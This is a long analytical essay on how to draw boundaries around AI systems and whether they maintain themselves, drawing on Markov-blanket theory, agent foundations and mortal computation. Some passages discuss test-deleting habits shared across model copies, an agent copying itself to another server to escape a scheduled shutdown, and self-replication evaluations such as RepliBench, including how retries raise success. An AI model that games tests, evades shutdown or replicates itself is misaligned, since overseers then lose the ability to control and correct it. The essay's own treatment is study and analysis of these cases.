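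Researchers have proposed several boundaries for an AI system. Loi (2026) reports in *This Is So Claude!* that Douglas and colleagues distinguish six: the weights, a single instance, the collective of instances, a lineage of models, a character, and the model with its surrounding software. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five "self-conceptions", including the weights, the instance and the whole model family, each with rules for when the self persists and when it ends. Loi points out that a model's ability to adopt a boundary doesn't show that the boundary is real. Testing for statistical independence doesn't rely on what a model writes about itself.

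### Five candidates

| Candidate | Internal states | Sensory states | Active states | Does the blanket hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | the numbers | training updates; none in use | values that computers read from the file | yes, but trivially |
| One conversation | the network's calculations | incoming text | text the model writes | nearly, over its history, if the weights are known |
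| Agent with tools and memory | calculations, notes, surrounding program | messages and results from outside | commands and messages sent out | only if nobody else edits the notes |
| All running copies | calculations in every conversation | all incoming text | all outgoing text | nearly, on the same terms as one conversation |
| Data centre with its operators | machines, weights, conversations, staff | network traffic, electricity, news | outgoing traffic, payments, waste heat | only loosely |

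The stored weights pass the test because a quantity that never changes is independent of everything else, with or without a blanket. A printed phone book would pass for the same reason. The weights do change during training, but their starting values and the full record of updates determine their final values. The record then screens the weights off from the outside world only because it already contains all the information about them.

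A single conversation comes closest to the textbook picture of a Markov blanket. The outside world affects the network's calculations only through incoming text, the calculations affect the world only through outgoing text, and no token takes direct input from both sides. These are the conditions for a blanket over histories, and a text interface meets them more neatly than a cell membrane does. If the weights are known, the complete text determines the calculations, so nothing else in the world adds information about them. The latest token alone would not be enough. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time, whereas a model that takes its own output as input has a loop and runs over time.

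Even with this boundary, some influences can reach the inside without passing through the text. How a chip rounds its sums can depend on how many other users' requests it is processing, which slightly changes the calculations. A service may also send different turns of a conversation to different models, and this choice bypasses the text unless the record shows which model answered. Loi reports that Beckmann and Butlin treat a change of model as the end of one "virtual instance", even if the user sees a single conversation.

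Adding tools and memory makes the boundary less clear. Suppose the agent keeps its notes in a file that human engineers also edit. The file doesn't fit the definition of an internal state, because the engineers change it directly. If it is part of the blanket instead, both sides affect it, so knowing its contents can make them statistically dependent, when the blanket should make them independent. A log of who wrote each line would solve the problem, because the engineers' lines would be sensory states and the agent's lines active ones. The boundary also moves whenever the agent gains or loses a tool. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that even in biological agents the Markov property doesn't pick out a unique or fixed boundary. He welcomes this, because it suits the view that a mind can extend into its tools.

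The data centre with its operators includes the power supply and the people who repair the machines, so it matters most for whether AI systems maintain themselves. It also has the most porous boundary of the candidates, because operators go home, talk to customers and read the news, and bring back information that doesn't pass through the building's cables. A modeller could count everything the operators see and hear as sensory states, but the blanket would then have to move with the operators when they leave the building.

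### Copies that agree without a signal

Two copies of a model can behave alike without exchanging messages. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of one half to training having given the model a habit of deleting failed tests instead of fixing the code. When a test fails, each copy plans to delete it nine times in ten if the model has the habit and one time in ten if it doesn't.

Two copies at different companies now each face a failed test, and neither has written anything. The probability that a given copy plans a deletion is 0.5. The probability that both do is

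0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

If the two copies were independent, the probability that both plan to delete would be 25 per cent. But learning that the first copy plans to delete raises the probability that the second does too from 50 to 82 per cent. The first copy's text cannot account for this link, because it does not yet show the plan. The text is therefore not a Markov blanket, since the copy's internal state carries information about the second copy that the text lacks.

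The link disappears once the observer knows the weights well enough to tell whether the habit exists. One could therefore restore the blanket by adding the weights to it. But the weights would then be part of each conversation's boundary, although many people would call them the model itself.

While the weights stay the same, a defender could reasonably reply that they are constants, like the mass of an electron, and that an observer's ignorance about a constant is not a physical connection. Over a year, though, companies replace old weights with new ones, and all the copies that use them change together. The weights are then a variable, and the copies are independent only given the value of that variable.

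Bacterial clones also behave alike because they share genes, but biologists count them separately. Each clone has its own copy of the DNA, so a mutation in one doesn't change the others. By contrast, many AI conversations can run from a single set of weights in a computer's memory, and changing those weights affects all of them at once. An engineer could change the weights to find out which conversations depend on the same physical copy, without deciding whether those conversations make up one agent.

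In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) ran into the problem of copies with a program that searches unlabelled data for agents by grouping related variables and testing each group for an approximate blanket. The program classed separate solar panels as one agent when they all responded to the sun in the same way, and it quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources. Zarncke warns that overlooking a common cause can misplace a boundary, and worries mainly about agents built on language models. Copies of a model have their weights as a common cause, as the panels have the sun. Copies working on different tasks would differ more than the panels did, so whether the program merged them would depend on the tasks and on how much leakage its test allowed.

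Copies can also become connected by communicating with each other. The newsletter Import AI (2026) predicts that more capable agents will create their own communication systems increasingly often, which would help them form a collective.

### Boundaries as measured leaks

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to define agents mathematically. One of its researchers, Andrew Critch, wanted a definition of boundaries that would help with problems such as containment (confining an AI system to a restricted set of output channels). *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world into an environment E, a system's interior V, and a boundary with an active part A and a passive part P. These correspond closely to Friston's four kinds of state, but Critch doesn't expect the separation to be exact, and he measures the leaks in each direction.

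Infiltration is the information that enters without passing through the passive boundary. For one time step it is

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where the primes mark the next step. The formula measures how much knowing the environment improves a prediction of the interior and the active boundary, for someone who already knows the present state of everything inside. Exfiltration is the information that leaves the interior without passing through the active boundary.

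Suppose that at each step there is a one-in-ten chance that an engineer edits the agent's notes, and that the notes then show whether an edit took place. Infiltration is about 0.47 bits per step if the notes are part of the interior, and zero if the edit instead arrives as a message that the agent has to read first. Critch's measure can therefore compare two designs for the same agent, which a yes-or-no test for a blanket cannot do.

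Critch also requires the system to make decisions that maintain its boundary and keep its decision-making going. This excludes pebbles and makes his definition closer to the self-maintenance tests than to Friston's definition. He rejects the assumption that organisms minimise free energy, because he thinks many settle for what is good enough. He thinks organisms persist because they tend to preserve their ability to make decisions, rather than because they minimise surprise.

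Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, welcomed the attention to the direction of influence but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. He expected some parts to seem controlled by both sides, or by neither. The shared notes file, for example, seems controlled by both.

Some theorists would accept that copies form one agent. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a mathematical function wherever that function runs. Critch observes that such an agent draws its boundary around everything that runs the same function. He objects that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of algorithms, because someone still has to decide when two nearly identical algorithms count as the same. That decision is difficult for two copies with the same weights but different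 instructions.

### An agent that moves between servers

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a Markov blanket cannot follow an agent as it moves. The argument assumes that a blanket is a fixed set of variables in a causal model of the world. If an agent's movements depend on what it encounters, no fixed set encloses the whole agent and nothing else.

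Software can move in this way even without a robot's body. Suppose a data centre runs the coding agent on server 1 or server 2, depending on demand from other customers. A blanket around server 1's memory misses the agent whenever it runs on server 2, and a blanket around both servers' memory also encloses other customers' programs. A modeller could define a variable as "the agent's state, wherever it is", but Demski replied that anyone who can do this has already found the agent and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

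John Wentworth, who also works on agent foundations, objected that a blanket can be any quantity that makes the two sides independent, including one that a modeller calculates from the whole state of the world, and need not be a fixed set of variables in a causal model. Demski suggested the temperature of an animal's skin as an example, since someone can know the temperature without knowing where the skin is. He added a note to his post that the original argument had made an unnecessary assumption. But he pointed out that a blanket without a causal model may no longer distinguish inputs from outputs, a distinction that Critch's definition needs.

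Quantities like Wentworth's are easy to define for a deployed AI agent, because the operators' software records where each program is running. The boundary then follows the agent because engineers gave the agent a label. If the agent copied itself to a machine outside those records, the copy would have no label, and finding it would require another method, such as Zarncke's or the one Beck and Ramstead proposed for moving blankets.

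### Changing what an agent's actions do

A causal test looks for agents by changing the world and seeing what adapts. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. In their simplest example, a mouse chooses between going left and going right on ice, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds it with probability

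0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if the pipe became wider.

On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would keep giving the same signals if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in machine learning, where a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

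A conversation with a language model is harder to classify. If someone tells the model that a command which used to delete files now archives them, it may change its plan although its weights stay the same. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed, so it seems fair to inform the model too, even though one could describe its response as part of a single fixed policy. By this standard, the conversation may count as an agent, although the weights alone do not.

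The test does not solve the problem of copies. Kenton and colleagues describe a game in which a robot helps a human and both have the same objective. Their algorithm assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as a mistake and hope to correct. For the same reason, it could merge copies that share an objective. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out an agent's goal, the algorithm may label a means to that goal as the goal itself.

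### When a machine's states can count as beliefs

Choosing a boundary doesn't settle whether the inside has beliefs about the outside. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives an exact condition for consistently interpreting a machine as having such beliefs. An observer assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over hidden causes, and supplies a model of how those causes produce the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after each input, the distribution assigned to the machine's new state is the one Bayes' rule gives when the old distribution is updated on that input.

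One example is a counter that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation, such as heads and tails. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two biased coins produced the results. If one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, and both were equally likely at first, each head doubles the odds on the first coin. A count of +2, meaning two more heads than tails, gives odds of 4 to 1. If the coins instead land heads 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the same count gives odds of 81 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and an observer cannot tell which is correct by examining the counter's workings.

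The condition concerns only the machine's own dynamics, so its beliefs can be consistent but false. It does not require the steady state that the classical free energy principle assumes. Virgo and colleagues did not know whether the principle could be restated as a condition of this kind. They also showed that every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which there is nothing to learn. While the system is in use, its stored weights have only this trivial interpretation, because they never change in response to an input. The calculations in a conversation do change with each token, so they might support a richer interpretation, but someone would have to find a model that satisfies the condition.

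Virgo, Biehl and colleagues later proved, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), that if a system can keep itself or its environment within some set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment. The observer chooses which states are good, and the beliefs may be trivial. Both papers start with a machine that already has inputs, so neither can determine whether the coding agent ends at its text or at the walls of the data centre.

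### Separate parts in machines

The division claim concerns what lies inside the boundary, and computers contain many separate parts. Fields and colleagues cite transistors, which have separate power inputs because engineers designed them that way. This example shows that the separation can be useful, but not that the free energy principle produces it.

Software modules are even weaker evidence. Fields and colleagues mention them to illustrate how people choose a description to suit their interests. A programmer specifies what a module takes in and gives out, and leaves power to the hardware and memory management to the operating system. Programmers divide software mainly so that they can change one part without understanding the rest. Two modules may share a processor, memory and power supply. A program split into services that exchange messages often uses more energy than an undivided one,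 because the computers have to encode and send the messages.

Fields and colleagues also contrast organisms, which often face a shortage of energy, with technologies designed for an effectively unlimited supply. If that contrast were accurate, their argument from scarcity would not apply to machines, but some machines do face limits. A phone chip would overheat if it ran all its circuits at full speed, so designers divide it into blocks that can be switched off when idle. This division resembles the separation of competing measurements in Fields's argument more closely than the transistor does, but it is also the work of designers.

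Trained neural networks offer a fairer test of whether lowering surprisal produces modules, because engineers fix only the overall layout and training sets the connections. Training a language model lowers the average surprisal of the next token, a quantity close to the one in the free energy principle. The example of a tiny network shows why lowering it need not produce modules.

Suppose a network has to copy two unrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, to two outputs through two hidden units, which add up their weighted inputs. In the modular solution, each hidden unit carries one input. In the mixed solution, one hidden unit carries (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the outputs recombine them. Both solutions copy the inputs perfectly, so they have the same prediction error. But removing a hidden unit ruins one output in the modular network and both outputs in the mixed one.

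A penalty on connections can break the tie between the modular and mixed networks. The modular network has four connections of strength 1, while the mixed one has eight of strength about 0.71. If the penalty is proportional to strength, it totals 4 for the modular network and 5.66 for the mixed one. If it is proportional to the square of the strength, as in a common training penalty, it totals 4 for both. Whether scarcity favours modules therefore depends on how the penalty scales with connection strength. Removing a connection also may not save much energy, since ordinary chips usually multiply by a weight even when it is zero.

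Larger networks contain nonlinear units, so the two kinds of solution need not perform equally well, and training alone might favour one of them. Engineers also build in some divisions. In a "mixture of experts", a layer contains many small networks, and a selector runs only a few for each token. If 4 of 64 equal-sized experts run, they do one-sixteenth of the arithmetic that all 64 would. The experts resemble Fields's components, which take turns on a limited budget, but engineers chose the number of experts and built the selector before training began.

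To test the division claim, researchers could train the same network several times, each time with a different penalty on its connections. They could then disable groups of units and measure whether losing each group affected one skill or many. If higher penalties produced more separate groups at the same level of accuracy, scarcity of connections would have divided the network without anyone designing the parts. The researchers would still have added the penalty themselves, because lowering surprisal does not require one.

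## Whether AI systems maintain themselves

When a coding agent crashes overnight, its surrounding program may restart it while a technician replaces the broken fan in its server. Whether the agent maintains itself depends on what the phrase means. It could mean that an observer can describe the agent as minimising variational free energy, that the agent acts to preserve its goals or its operation, or that it produces and repairs what it runs on. The five tests for a self-maintaining agent mostly concern the third meaning. A system can satisfy the first two, which are easier, without coming close to passing the tests.

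A system can fit the free energy description without doing anything to preserve itself. For example, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word does nothing to stop its owner from deleting it, but an observer can fairly describe it as minimising free energy. As the owner types, the keyboard raises the probability of the words that person uses. If the probability it gives "home" after "going" rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the surprisal of that word falls from 2.3 to 0.9 nats.

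An agent can also act to keep itself running without making anything it runs on. Suppose a company tells an agent to fix as many software faults as it can in ten days, at ten faults a day, and the agent learns that its server will shut down after the fourth day. It will fix 40 faults if it stays, but 95 if it spends half a day copying itself to another server. An agent that pursues its goal well will therefore copy itself unless something else in its training or instructions prevents it. It would do so even without a drive to survive, because it can't finish its goal once someone has switched it off. It would still depend on people to build the servers and replace their disks.

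### Passive models and the loop from action to perception

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and two colleagues (2024) call the models in generative AI passive. These models learn from large collections of text or images to produce more of them. The researchers accept that brains also use generative models, but argue that an animal's model has to predict and control how the animal's own actions affect what it senses. Each action tests the model, and since the actions also keep the animal alive, the model stays tied to its body and the world. They think that genuine understanding requires this kind of contact, which generative AI lacks.

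Acting can give information that watching doesn't. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and people open umbrellas only when it rains. Someone who sees an open umbrella in the street can be certain of rain, but opening one indoors leaves the chance of rain at 30 per cent. An animal that acts has to learn the difference between these cases, while a model that only predicts records of umbrellas and weather may not. The contrast is weaker for text, because people write about what they did and what happened next. A model that learns from laboratory reports and repair manuals has read about the results of many actions, although it took none of them itself.

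Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that the difference is mostly of degree. They treat a language model as an unusual active inference agent. Its training resembles perception, because both adjust a generative model to reduce prediction error. Its outputs are its active states, and they change the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them to other software or pick up ideas from them. Some of these changes appear in the text used to train later models, so the model's actions feed back into its perception. In 2023 this feedback was slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and most effects of the old model never reached the new one.

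They also use the comparison to explain why language models state falsehoods. They liken training to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. A listener who hears that a woman has drawn her sword can't tell whether this is history, a fantasy tale or a video game. A predictor without a fixed standpoint should be expected to mix up such worlds. The model also receives its own output as input, much like a person who can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences, and so opens an umbrella and concludes that it must be raining.

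Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways of closing the loop, each faster than the one before. A model's published text could enter its successor's training data, developers could train later versions on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously from responses to its output. Successive models would have to be similar enough for each to identify with the last. They expected a closed loop to make models more aware of themselves, just as a person who saw the world only through dozens of security cameras could wave a hand to find out which figure on the screens was them. They also expected such models to start changing the world to match their predictions.

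### What agents of 2026 change

The word "passive" no longer fits the most active AI systems. A coding agent of 2026 runs a program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again, sometimes for hours. To do this well, it has to predict what its commands will do, and the results often show within seconds whether it was right. Developers also train such agents by letting them act in software environments and rewarding good results, so the agents learn partly from their own actions. Kulveit and colleagues had already counted web search, learning within a conversation and rewarded action during training as minimal versions of the loop, and all three have since become ordinary.

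The longer loop, in which a model's actions change its weights, is still mostly open. The weights of a large general-purpose model normally stay fixed after deployment, so what an agent discovers on Monday affects its work on Tuesday only through its notes. Some companies train later versions on users' conversations, but months may pass before an action has any effect on the weights.

Feeding a model's outputs back into its later inputs need not produce the drive that Kulveit and colleagues predicted, either. A model could, in principle, fill the web with bland text that its successor would find easy to predict. If ordinary text has an average surprisal of 3 per token, bland text has 1, and bland text makes up a fifth of next year's training data, the average falls to 2.6. But ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the text it receives, not for making next year's text more predictable.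 The drive would require some process that favours models for their effect on later inputs. Developers mostly reward agents for finishing tasks, which can involve many surprises.

Pezzulo and colleagues' point about bodily need has held up better. In highlights reprinted on the blog MindBlog, they credit organisms with a "sense of mattering" and suggest that future AI systems could learn what their surroundings allow them to do before, or instead of, learning passively. A coding agent already learns some of what software allows it to do. But if it misjudges where a fault lies, it writes another correction or gives up, without any damage to its weights, whereas a bacterium that misjudges where the sugar is may starve.

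*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) proposes giving an artificial agent norms of its own by having it minimise expected free energy, which is roughly the free energy it predicts for each course of action open to it. The paper also considers the objection that such an agent might be only a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that real autonomy might require a material body. The objection has some force, because a programmer could give an agent a strong preference for keeping a number called "energy" above 20, and the agent might act to keep it there, but nothing need happen to the agent if the number fell to zero.

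According to UCLA Health, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, recently proposed giving AI systems lasting internal signals of such things as uncertainty and processing load, and testing whether a system stays stable when someone disrupts its internal states. These signals could make a system more reliable. But the proposal has the same difficulty, because a system could pass the tests by correcting values in its memory while its power supply was failing.

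Fields and colleagues explain why this gap is easy to overlook. Models of active inference usually represent food as one more observation the agent prefers, which makes it hard to distinguish activity that obtains energy from other activity. Modellers also tend to treat the power supply as infrastructure. A coding agent's data centre, for example, supplies its power and removes its waste heat. The agent usually receives no information about its electricity supply, so it cannot tell whether that supply is secure or about to fail.

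### Programs that die with their hardware

One response is to design machines whose programs can't outlast their hardware. Ordinary software is "immortal" because an engineer can copy it to a new computer when the old one fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed the alternative, called mortal computation, in 2022, and *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) develops it using the free energy principle. In such a system, a network might run on a chip whose components all differ slightly and learn settings that work only on that chip, so everything it has learned is lost when the chip fails.

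The practical attraction is lower energy use. Ororbia and Friston report that moving data between a processor and a separate memory chip takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on the data. If fetching a number takes 100 units of energy and using it once takes 1, doing the arithmetic inside the memory saves about 99 per cent of the energy. If the processor uses each number 50 times before fetching another, the saving falls to two-thirds. Ororbia and Friston also expect a mortal computer to approach the Landauer limit. Their argument about memory doesn't establish this, because a computer that doesn't move its data must still switch transistors, which use far more energy than that limit.

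Their definition of a mortal computer has five conditions:

1. Its physical form includes a Markov blanket and an internal structure that models its surroundings.
2. It has a set of states that it must stay in to persist, and acts to obtain the resources for this. Overheating and fatigue are examples of what it might monitor.
3. It regulates those states, as an animal regulates its temperature.
4. It infers, learns and selects its own structure by lowering free energy.
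5. Its designers develop the hardware and software together.

Ororbia and Friston then describe three classes of mortal computer. Homeostatic ones correct disturbances, allostatic ones also regulate themselves in anticipation of their needs, and autopoietic ones can repair and copy themselves as well. Only an autopoietic machine would have a good chance of passing the tests for self-maintenance. Their examples of existing mortal computers include Ashby's homeostat, which could reset its own switches but couldn't make new ones, and xenobots, small living structures that researchers build from frog cells. Xenobots can heal, but only because the cells they are built from could already maintain themselves.

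Mortality is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for self-maintenance. The music on a wax recording is lost if the only copy breaks, but the wax does nothing to protect itself. Conversely, an AI system that ran its own mines, chip factories and power stations would maintain itself even if its software could move freely between computers.

Having something to lose also does not give a machine a reason to protect it. Ororbia and Friston write of a "primal impetus" to preserve identity, but they concede in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the free energy principle only lets us describe a persisting thing as if it had such an aim. In an artificial mortal computer, the impetus would have to come from the second condition, that the machine has states it acts to preserve. Engineers would need to build in this behaviour or set up a process that selects for it.

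The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, who have asked whether machines could develop autonomous agency, emphasise the material that living things are made of. The material makes a practical difference, because a cell's enzymes help to make more enzymes, whereas a silicon chip calculates without making silicon. But none of the five tests requires a particular material, so they don't rule out a self-maintaining machine built from something else.

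### A simulated network that regrows its connections

In October 2025, Michael McCulloch described an artificial system that he presented as maintaining itself by minimising free energy. The subtitle of his paper, *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (McCulloch, 2025), calls it a dissipative system, meaning one that keeps its form only while energy flows through it. The system is a simulated neural network that runs on a graphics chip. Its artificial neurons are arranged in blocks, with groups of connections between them. A table called the Trophic Field Map keeps a slow running average of how strongly each possible group of connections affects the network's error. The program removes whole groups that are weak and have a low average, and adds new ones where the average is high.

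To test self-repair, McCulloch let the network finish learning, deleted three-quarters of its connection groups at random and left it to recover. The error fell back to at most 4.7 times its level before the damage. This partial recovery relied on the map, which survived the deletion and still recorded which connections had been useful. Erasing the map as well, or regrowing connections at random, would show how much of the recovery depends on that record.

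The term "free energy" in the subtitle is an interpretation, since the network reduces its prediction error, which McCulloch treats as an approximation to variational free energy. His main experiments involve prediction without action. When he trained the network to land a simulated spacecraft, he used standard reward learning instead of active inference. "Dissipative" is also an interpretation, because he doesn't report measuring the electrical energy the chip used.

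McCulloch also revives the early argument for the principle, that a system whose surprise keeps rising cannot last, but his results for this network point the other way. After the network learned a second task, its performance on the first was worse by 8,745 per cent, yet the network still existed. A single learning step then brought it back to within 1.4 per cent of its original performance. His figure of 98.6 per cent "retention" comes from this recovery, so it reflects how quickly the network recovered the task, not how well it had remembered it.

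"Self-maintaining" therefore means that a program restored part of its own structure in a computer's memory. This could be useful to engineers who want networks that tolerate damage. But the graphics chip was intact throughout, and the program could not have repaired it.

### Copying a model to other computers

Self-replication tests measure whether an AI system could keep itself running by copying itself to new machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses a benchmark called RepliBench. AISI divides the task into component abilities, including obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and acquiring money or computing power.

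AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that several of these abilities were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments. Success rates on the self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to figures from the report quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI judged that models were still "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The report's RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, and newer agents are considerably more capable, so the success rates and AISI's conclusions may no longer hold.

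An agent's success rates on separate tasks also don't directly show how often it would complete the whole process. Suppose replication took four independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success. If one failure ended the attempt, an agent would succeed 13 per cent of the time. If it could try each step up to three times, it would succeed 77 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success therefore depends a lot on whether anyone notices the failures.

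Even an agent that succeeded every time would not produce the computers it runs on. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm copied itself to thousands of computers on the early internet, but it did not make any of those computers. An AI agent that spread in the same way would still need people to build, power and repair the computers.

A more interesting case would be an agent that earned money and used it to rent a server. Hosting companies eventually delete the files of customers who stop paying, so the agent's files, like a bacterium's enzymes, would last only as long as the agent kept working. This would make the agent precarious, unlike ordinary software. But the hosting company's staff would still replace the server's broken parts. A larger system that included both the agent and the staff might do its own repairs, but in that sense any company that employs engineers also repairs itself.

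### Four systems compared

The table below applies the five tests to particular examples. The chatbot is one conversation and the weights it uses, and the agent is a coding agent with its notes and surrounding program. The robot is a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low.

Recharging powers the robot's motors and also protects its lithium-ion battery, which may never recover if it stands empty for months. Most of the robot's other parts wear out faster when it works than when it stands idle, the reverse of what happens in a bacterium. The agent can restore a deleted file from a backup or correct a fault in its surrounding program, if it has permission to change them. It may also act to avoid a shutdown that would interfere with its task, as in the example of the two servers.

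| Test | Chatbot | Long-running agent | Robot | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do its parts decay sooner when its activity stops? | no | no, unless it pays for its own server | only the battery | yes |
| Does it rebuild damaged parts? | no | software and files only | no | yes |
| Do its parts and processes sustain one another? | no | to a small extent, in software | only charging and movement | yes |
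| Does it change behaviour that would destroy it? | no | sometimes, in pursuit of a goal | yes, when the battery runs low | yes |
| Does it do the work of maintenance itself? | no | some of the work on software | recharging only | yes |
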